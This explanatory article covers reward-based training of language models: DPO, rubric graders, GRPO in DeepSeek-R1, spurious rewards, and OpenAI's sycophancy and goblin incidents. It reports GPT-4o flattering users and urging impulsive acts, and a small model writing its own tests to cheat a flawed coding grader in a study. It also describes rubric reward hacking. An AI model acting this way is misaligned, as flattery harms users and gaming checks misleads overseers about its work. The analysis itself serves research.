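Since the KL penalty has an exact solution, developers can run the calculation backwards. If a policy is the best response to some reward, its probabilities reveal that reward:

reward = β × log(new probability / reference probability) + a constant for the prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, replaces the reward model's output with this expression. It then trains the language model on the comparisons with the same cross-entropy loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

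In the example with reference probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, suppose labelers choose the second answer 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies a reward difference of 1. The DPO loss is then lowest at probabilities of 0.46 and 0.54 with β = 1, and at 0.04 and 0.96 with β = 0.25, the same values as before.

In real data, each pair usually has only one label, as most of InstructGPT's pairs did. No parameter setting minimizes the loss on such a pair alone, because the loss keeps falling as the model favors the preferred answer more strongly, however large β is. This preference stays limited because the same parameters are also used for other comparisons, or because training stops.

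DPO doesn't remove the problem of overoptimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that models trained with DPO and similar methods also get worse after moving too far from the reference model, and that the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fits these results well. The study used how often GPT-4 preferred the answers as a stand-in for their true quality.

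### AI graders and written principles

Developers have also replaced many of the labelers, either with programs that check answers, as for DeepSeek-R1, or with language models that follow written instructions. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful using a short list of written principles instead of human labels about harm. They had a model revise its own answers to follow a principle, then fine-tuned a model on the revisions. Next, they had a model choose which of two answers fitted a principle better, and trained the reward model on these choices.

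As with Claude's constitution, a principle affects the parameters only through the examples and grades made from it. Suppose the principle is to avoid helping with violence, but the grader marks down every answer that mentions a knife. The reward model then learns from the same comparisons as if the principle had banned any mention of knives, and training discourages recipes that mention them.

Many developers now give the grader a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and use the weighted share of criteria it marks as met as the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubrics for medical and science questions and checked the grades against a panel of three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria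 early in training and 65% by the end. The grader's common mistakes included accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

A stronger grader made far fewer mistakes, and its error rate did not grow, but the answers still seemed to get worse overall. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

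The rubrics may explain why. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. If a rubric gives nine points for required facts and one for having no errors, an answer that adds two required facts and a falsehood gains a point overall. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence for this explanation is correlational. If it is right, the grader applied the written criteria correctly, but the criteria left out much of what makes an answer good.

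In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had described. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and had a stronger model grade it every 20 steps on a separate set of questions. The score from the stronger model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training grader climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the score from the stronger model fell 21.5 points from its peak. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step reduced that fall to 16.4 points, perhaps because no single trick then earned reward every time.

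Another remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that this should raise the final true reward, under the simplifying assumption that a and b stay the same after each retraining. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but helps less with each round.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on short stories, with a strong language model standing in for a human expert. Training against a weak grader raised the expert's score at first, but within a few hundred steps the score started to fall. Even at its peak, the gain was only 8% of the gain from training on the expert's own grades. Regularly fine-tuning the grader on the expert's written feedback about new stories raised this to about 80%, with up to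 a twentieth as many expert grades. The timing of these updates can matter, because Ye and Benton found it difficult to reverse overoptimisation.

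## Flattery and goblins: two ChatGPT habits traced to rewards

InstructGPT learned from a single reward model. By 2025, OpenAI was training the models behind ChatGPT on rewards from many sources at once, and that year users noticed two unintended habits. GPT-4o started to flatter people in April, and GPT-5.1 started to mention goblins in November. OpenAI traced both habits to particular rewards and published its findings.

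### Thumbs-up clicks as a reward

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users complained right away about unearned praise. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it "has potential". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

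OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, already prohibited this flattery. The version dated two weeks before the update had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under the spec, a model should not change the facts in an answer to suit the user's opinion, or simply praise work it is asked to critique. The spec also prohibits comforting white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. OpenAI marks "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as a violation, because the model would be lying to make the user less anxious.

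Like Claude's constitution, these rules could affect the parameters only through training examples and rewards. OpenAI says it considers several factors when it sets rewards, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they agree with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. What the model learns depends on how much weight each factor gets.

The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

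Adding a new reward can weaken the influence of existing rewards, even if they stay the same. Suppose the existing rewards give a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while 60% of users would click thumbs-up on the candid answer and 90% on the flattering one. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer earns 0.76 and the flattering one 0.66. If clicks make up half, the candid answer earns 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75. The two answers tie when clicks make up 40%. Above that share, every expected update makes flattery more likely, even though the existing rewards are still higher for the candid answer.

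OpenAI often tests adjustments separately and then combines them, which can hide this kind of problem. Suppose a candid answer starts 0.2 ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08. Any one change leaves the candid answer 0.12 ahead, so each looks harmless when tested alone, but all three together put it 0.04 behind.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A click records how someone feels when they read an answer. If the owner of the cereal cafe clicks thumbs-up in April and goes bankrupt in October, the bankruptcy doesn't affect the reward.

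It is less clear how much of the flattery came from the clicks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees who examined the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI was more cautious, saying in an early assessment that each of the changes may have played a part. Neither of its accounts gives the weights or the result of retraining the model without the clicks.

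Some evidence also suggests that the flattery began before the update. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the March version. If OpenAI first used the clicks as a reward in April, as its account implies, some of the flattery must have had another source. One possible source is ordinary human comparisons of answers, since people may prefer flattering answers there too.

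### Tests that shared the reward's blind spot

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and the results generally looked good on its standard evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Engineers had built many versions of the update and narrowed them down to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Staff called the winner HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

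But the A/B test was a poor check on this reward. OpenAI says such tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The company had also trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, so if flattery earns a thumbs-up, it raises both the reward and the test result. Choosing the most popular of several versions also adds some selection, much like best-of-n sampling, which can cause overoptimisation too.

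Some people who talked to the model noticed something wrong. A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, and three employees recalled that the team set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The company went with the positive numbers over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

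On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. This reduced the flattery without changing the model's parameters. The next day the company began restoring the March version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

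The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and the problem continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of a problem that lasted through the spring and summer, and it's unclear from these cases how much flattery contributed. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less, and some users complained that it was colder. By October, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

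### A reward for a nerdy personality

As one remedy for the flattery, OpenAI announced that it would let users choose among several personalities. The goblin habit came from OpenAI's training for one of them, called "Nerdy".

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in their check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time. The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins" among the phrases users reported.

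The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked where the word "goblin" appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Some of the difference came from the personality's system prompt, in which OpenAI told the model to be a playful, unapologetically nerdy mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But the prompt didn't include an instruction to mention goblins, and it doesn't explain why the mentions became more common from one model to the next.

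The researchers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. Among the rewards, the one meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

This figure is the share of datasets in which answers with creature words scored higher. OpenAI does not say how much higher, or whether the grader was a reward model or a language model following instructions. The comparison also can't distinguish whether the grader rewarded the creatures themselves or playful answers that happened to include them. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and regrading the answer would help settle that.

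### How the habit spread to other answers

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on. But during training, mentions of the two words rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let the score for mentioning a goblin be:

score = w₀ + w₁ × (personality on)

The last term is w₁ when the personality is on and zero when it is off. The chance of a goblin is 1 / (1 + e^−score), which is the softmax formula with two options. Suppose w₀ is −6 and w₁ is 2, so the score is −4 with the personality on and −6 with it off.

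With the personality on, raising either weight by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1. The score has the same slope with respect to both weights, so each update moves them by the same amount. If training raises the score from −4 to −2, each weight rises by 1. The score with the personality off is just w₀, so it also rises, from −6 to −5, even though no answer with the personality off ever earned a reward.

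In this version, goblins become 6.6 times as common with the personality on but only 2.7 times as common with it off, so the habit spreads less beyond the personality than OpenAI saw. If a rare word's frequency grows by the same proportion in both conditions, its score has risen by about the same amount in both, so nearly all of the change must have gone into parameters that affect the score whether or not the personality is on. That is plausible in a large network. Suppose nine always-active weights that add up to −6 replace w₀, and only one weight depends on the personality. Raising the score by 2 with the personality on takes an increase of 0.2 in each of the ten weights, which raises the score with the personality off by 1.8.

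| | Chance of a goblin, personality on | Chance of a goblin, personality off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| After, one shared weight | 11.9% | 0.67% |
| After, nine shared weights | 11.9% | 1.48% |

With nine shared weights, goblins become 6.6 times as common with the personality on and 6.0 times as common with it off.

Another solution would have confined the habit to the personality. In the two-weight version, leaving w₀ at −6 and raising w₁ to 4 gives the same score of −2 with the personality on, and so the same reward, but adds no goblins when the personality is off. Gradient ascent doesn't reach this solution because the objective doesn't depend on what the model does in that case.

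How far the habit spreads should depend on how much the training prompt has in common with the others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* after reading about the goblins. They fine-tuned two small language models on answers that mentioned goblins, always under a single system prompt, then measured the habit under other prompts. Qwen3-4B, trained under "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 56% of test answers under that prompt and 39% under the others.

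Training under the opening sentence of OpenAI's own Nerdy prompt gave a very different result. The habit was 62 percentage points more common under that prompt than elsewhere, so it hardly spread. This doesn't fit well with the simplest account of what happened at OpenAI.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that affects its answers under every prompt, and that a trained habit spreads widely when training changes this persona. They trained 120 models on four habits, including flattery and reward hacking. Before each run, they measured how far the training prompt moved the network's activations from their values with no system prompt. The further it moved them, the less the habit spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the toy model's terms, a prompt that moves the activations further puts more of the change into w₁.

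A model's earlier training also affects how much a habit spreads beyond the prompt used to train it. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under the Nerdy-style prompt as it would with no prompt, before teaching it a habit. This cut the gap between the training prompt and other prompts from 26 points to 6 for a habit of agreeing with users' wrong answers, but only from 62 to 51 for the goblin habit. OpenAI's models had far more training than the ones in these experiments, which may have brought the Nerdy prompt closer to the default, but the goblin result suggests that this closeness doesn't fully explain the spread.

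The goblin experiments also used supervised examples, whereas OpenAI used rewards. Separately, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a flawed coding grader, which gave full reward if the model wrote its own test function and it ran without an error. They trained the model under a prompt describing an expert programmer. After training, the model cheated on 50% of problems under that prompt, 42% with no system prompt, and 54% under a prompt instructing it not to cheat. So reinforcement learning under one prompt can produce a habit that appears about as often under others, at least in a small model.

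### From rewarded answers to supervised examples

Shared parameters spread a habit within one model, but OpenAI describes how a habit can also pass from one model to the next. Reinforcement learning makes creature words more common in rollouts. Developers then reuse some of those rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the next model more likely to produce the words. When OpenAI's researchers searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also found other overused creature words, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

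Reusing answers as fine-tuning data can remove the condition that their reward depended on. If an answer written under the Nerdy prompt enters the data without that prompt, it trains the network to answer that way with the personality off. In the two-weight model, such an example raises only w₀.

Supervised training pulls a new model towards the rate at which a word appears in its data, so copying a model's answers doesn't by itself make the word more common. The rate climbs if the selection of answers favours the word. Suppose 1% of rollouts mention a goblin, and developers keep 30% of those but 20% of the rest because rollouts with goblins tend to score higher. Goblins then appear in 1.5% of the training examples. If each new model matches its examples and the selection stays the same, the rate reaches 7% after five rounds and 37% after ten. OpenAI did not describe how it selected its rollouts,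 so these numbers only illustrate how a modest preference could build up.

### Getting rid of the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, where goblins were most common, in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned them less. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces a GPT-5.5 drawing, made of text characters, that looks much more like a goblin than the unicorn OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had asked for.

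OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction suppressed the habit but left it in the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command that let users delete the instruction and restore the habit. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that had favoured mentions of creatures and filtered examples containing creature words out of the data.

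Filtering by word may miss training data that passes on a habit without mentioning it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers. The second model sometimes picked up the fondness for cats, although its training data never mentioned them. Nobody has shown that a fondness for goblins can spread this way, and the effect may not occur in OpenAI's full-scale training, because the paper attributes it to LoRA, the small add-on that Thinking Machines used in its experiments.

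Another approach is to make the objective depend on what the model does outside the rewarded setting. Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty on changes to the model's answers when there is no system prompt. When they taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the "helpful assistant" prompt, the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly to 61%. In the toy model, such a penalty would keep w₀ from changing, so the model would learn the behavior through w₁.

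OpenAI's evidence supports both routes, but it does not show how much each contributed. Use of the creature words grew in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt. That fits a change in shared parameters, but it also fits a model that had already learned the words from its fine-tuning data and needed only a small further change to use them more often. The increase in GPT-5.5 could have come from reused answers, from the faulty reward in its own training, or from both. To measure each route's contribution, OpenAI would need to train copies of one checkpoint with and without the Nerdy reward, and with and without the creature examples, and count how often each copy mentions goblins. It has reported no such comparison, and its account does not include goblin rates for any model trained after the fixes.

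## DeepSeek-R1: reward for correct answers

OpenAI's problems with flattery and goblins came from rewarding qualities that no program can check, such as a pleasing tone. But a program can grade the answers to many mathematics and programming problems. Researchers call training on such grades reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to write long solutions without any demonstrations of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this model and its successor, also named DeepSeek-R1, whose writing is more readable.

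### A program as the grader

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. The training questions included 26,000 mathematics problems, from regional contests to international olympiads. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek left out proofs because they were hard to check.

For code, the grader ran each program on hidden tests. Some competition websites keep their tests private, so DeepSeek had an earlier language model write programs that generate test inputs. Engineers used correct submissions to throw out invalid tests, then kept those that incorrect submissions failed.

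These graders are harder to fool than a reward model, but they check only the final answer. A model that guesses on a science question with four options earns the reward a quarter of the time. When the guess is right, the update makes whatever reasoning came before it more likely. DeepSeek still had good reason to prefer these graders to a reward model. When it trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, much like the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

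### GRPO, step by step

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is a variant of PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. PPO normally needs a critic to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. DeepSeek argues that this is barely feasible for long solutions, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers as the baseline.

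For each question, the model samples a group of answers and the grader scores each one. The advantage of an answer is:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four answers in a group earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average reward is 0.25. The squared distance from the average is 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. The mean of the four squared distances is 0.1875, and its square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

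Every token then gets the advantage of the answer it belongs to. The update raises the probability of each token in the right answer, including any false starts, and lowers the probability of each token in the wrong answers, including any correct steps. Clipping and a KL penalty limit these changes.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives a version of the objective that averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group. Each token in a wrong answer of 200 tokens then has a weight of −0.58 / 200 = −0.0029, and each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens has a tenth of that. Training therefore discourages each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one, which could encourage the model to write more when it is failing.

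If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the rewards produce no update. When the model gets a question right a quarter of the time, this happens in 32% of groups of four but only 1% of groups of sixteen, the size DeepSeek used. If it gets a question right only 1% of the time, 85% of groups of sixteen contain no right answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. A right answer has an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only one in a group of sixteen, but 0.26 if fifteen of the sixteen are right. This partly corrects the kind of imbalance seen between easy and hard images in Osband's digit experiment. With very large groups, a question with a 1% chance of success contributes on average a fifth as much as one with a 50% chance. Without the division, it would contribute a twenty-fifth as much.

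### Accuracy, length and mixed languages

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, by averaging its accuracy across 64 attempts at each problem. The model started at 15.6%. DeepSeek's January 2025 preprint gave the final score as 71.0%, and the version published in *Nature* later that year gave 77.9%. The two scores may come from different checkpoints. The *Nature* version reports that training ran for 10,400 updates and that accuracy jumped at update 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

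The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to many thousands, although the grader did not reward length. Longer solutions have room for checking a result or trying another method. If this makes them right more often, the updates raise the probability of tokens that continue a solution. DeepSeek asked three people to list words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found that these words became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and spiked after update 8,000. The length limit changed at about the same time, which may have contributed.

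Some of the AIME score could reflect memorized answers, because the competition took place a few months before the base model's training data ended in July 2024. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematics texts that might have overlapped with tests but acknowledges that its filter can't catch paraphrases. A better sign of real improvement is that R1 scored 78.8% on a Chinese olympiad held after July 2024, compared with 43.2% for the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3.

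R1-Zero's solutions were often hard to read, and some switched between languages. The questions were in Chinese or English, and the grader checked only the final answer, so mixing the two languages did not lower the reward.

For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of readable solutions. It then added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. A right answer with 90% of its reasoning in that language earns 1.9, while a wrong answer entirely in that language earns 1, so correctness still matters more. But once every answer in a group is right, only the language reward varies, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Rewards of 2.0, 1.9, 1.9 and 1.8 become advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Without the language reward, this group would have produced no update, but now it trains the model to reason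 in the target language.

DeepSeek tested this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With the reward, the mixing stayed stable, mathematics scores barely changed and coding scores fell slightly. The drop may be because switching languages helps a little with some problems, or because the second reward weakened the effect of the first. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people found the output easier to read.

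### Did the reward add ability?

R1-Zero's fivefold improvement on AIME could mean that training gave the model new methods, or that it made the model use existing methods more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

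For example, suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems, and after training it solves seven of them 95% of the time and never solves the other three.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 66.5% |
| 4 | 34% | 70% |
| 12 | 72% | 70% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 70% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models that various teams had trained for mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In Yue and colleagues' own training runs, accuracy on a single attempt at the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while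 the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

More attempts also mean more lucky guesses, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models solved. The base model solved 25 of these, and at least one of its solutions was valid for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with valid solutions for 23. Luck is even less likely to explain the results on code, because a program has to pass every test.

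Training with GRPO may lose solutions partly because it samples only a few answers per question. Yue and colleagues sampled eight in their runs. At that group size, a model with a 1% chance of solving a question produces no right answer 92% of the time, and then the rewards for that question don't reinforce the rare solution. Updates from other questions can make it even rarer. Reduced variety also contributes, but making the trained models' answers as random as the base model's didn't fully close the gap.

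This result is easy to overinterpret because a softmax policy gives every token a nonzero probability, so even an untrained network would eventually write a correct proof with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but respond that their base models succeed within a practical number of attempts.

However, improvements at each stage multiply over a long task. Suppose a task has ten stages and the base model has a 10% chance of completing each. It would finish the whole task about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the chance to 95% per stage, the model finishes about 60% of the time. The base model could already complete each stage occasionally, but it would not have finished the whole task in any practical number of attempts. Whether the improvement counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

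### Longer training and more compute

Yue and colleagues did not settle whether more training would let the trained models stay ahead of the base model. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still did better when given enough attempts.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a much longer run on a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that had already learned from R1's outputs. Engineers trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems. Its single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

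Progress was uneven. Near the end of the first stage, scores on held-out questions got worse. The engineers replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent checkpoint, since the old one was penalising useful changes, and scores started to rise again. Later the model began repeating its answers without stopping, so they added a penalty for that. After another plateau, they raised the number of answers per question from 16 to 32 and reset the reference model twice more, and scores rose again.

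These are single-attempt scores, so they don't show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with more attempts. *ProRL* (2025), another paper from NVIDIA, argues that prolonged training does expand the range of problems a model can solve.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both sides. A small Qwen model got 29 school-level problems wrong before training and right afterwards, but the untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. These problems were fairly easy, so the result may not hold for harder ones. In another experiment, most of the early gain came from putting answers in the required format. Training then seemed to level off, but 2,000 further updates with a constant learning rate raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under a lenient grader that ignored the format.

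The results of a given amount of training also depend on the base model. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 updates on a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters, and the trained model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. R1-Zero, which started from a far larger model, reached 77.9% in a similar number of updates. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists the cost as $202,000. DeepSeek concluded that further progress may require both stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

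### Selecting and improving strategies

Pretraining data is so large that researchers can't easily tell what a base model already knows. To avoid this problem, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) invented a kind of arithmetic in *Select and Improve* and controlled which methods a model saw before reinforcement learning.

Their problems used the numbers 0 to 10, replaced by arbitrary symbols, with results wrapping around at 11 like hours on a clock. In "evaluation" problems, the model starts with a number, applies a list of operations and gives the result. In "inversion" problems, it gets the operations and the result and has to find the starting number. For example, if adding 3 and then multiplying by 4 gives 7, the starting number is 7, because 7 + 3 = 10 and 4 × 10 = 40, which is 7 more than 33, a multiple of 11.

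A model can apply the operations in order, which suits evaluation, or undo them in reverse order, which suits inversion. Either method can solve both kinds of problem, but the less natural one requires harder algebra.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems with two to five operations. They used only forward solutions for some copies, only backward ones for others and a random mixture for the rest. They then used GRPO, with rewards only for the final answer, on problems with six to nine operations. The table gives accuracy on new problems of this length.

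| Method in the demonstrations | Evaluation, before and after GRPO | Inversion, before and after GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both, at random | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The models that had seen both methods learned to match the method to the problem, mostly within about 40 updates. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection. The models that had seen only one method never found the other, and continued to do poorly on the problems it would have made easy.

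The researchers call a second effect "strategy improvement". The backward-only models had no choice of method, but their success rate on long inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. They improved only when trained on harder problems. When the researchers ran GRPO on problems with two to five operations, as in the demonstrations, the models with a single method got slightly worse on longer problems.

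The researchers also tested chains of problems, where each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the models' ability from chains of two problems to chains of three to five, but only if the demonstrations had included some chains. Otherwise it gave no improvement, even though the models could solve the problems separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

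They never saw a new method emerge, but their runs lasted at most 1,000 updates on 1,024 problems. They cite *ProRL* as a sign that continued training on hard problems may produce new abilities, and say that how this happens is perhaps the most important question their work leaves open. Like Yue and colleagues and NVIDIA, they also used models far smaller than R1-Zero, so the largest systems could differ in how much they find new methods and how much they refine existing ones.

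### Random and wrong rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do, an inaccurate reward might sometimes work almost as well as an accurate one. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 updates under several different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

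| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the original model's 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers selected questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, then rewarded that answer. They assigned the random reward by coin flip, regardless of the answer. Unlike that model, Llama and OLMo models almost never benefited from the random or wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse.

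Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote its reasoning as Python code, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. During training with the random and wrong rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90% or more.

This explains only part of the gain. If every answer had switched to code and nothing else had changed, accuracy would have risen from 49.4% to 60.9%. Training with coin-flip rewards raised it to 70.8%, so nearly half of the gain must have another cause.

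Rewarding answers by coin flip can push a model in a consistent direction. This is also puzzling, because every answer is as likely to have a positive advantage as a negative one, so the pushes should cancel out on average. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which affects common and rare tokens differently.

With the clipping limits used for InstructGPT, the upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.9 is 1.08. A probability can't exceed 1, so upward pushes on this token always count in full, while downward pushes stop counting at 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.05 can reach both limits. Over many batches, this difference can make common behaviour more common without any information from the grader. For this Qwen model, common behaviour included writing code, which happened to be associated with right answers.

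Other researchers dispute this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two rival explanations. The first is that the model had seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. On a benchmark that did not overlap with the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the flawed rewards trigger recall of stored answers. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, fit this idea. On that test, the weak and flawed rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

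The second rival explanation is that stronger models benefit more from random rewards, regardless of model family. On this account, the clipping bias is too small to matter, and some models other than Qwen also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

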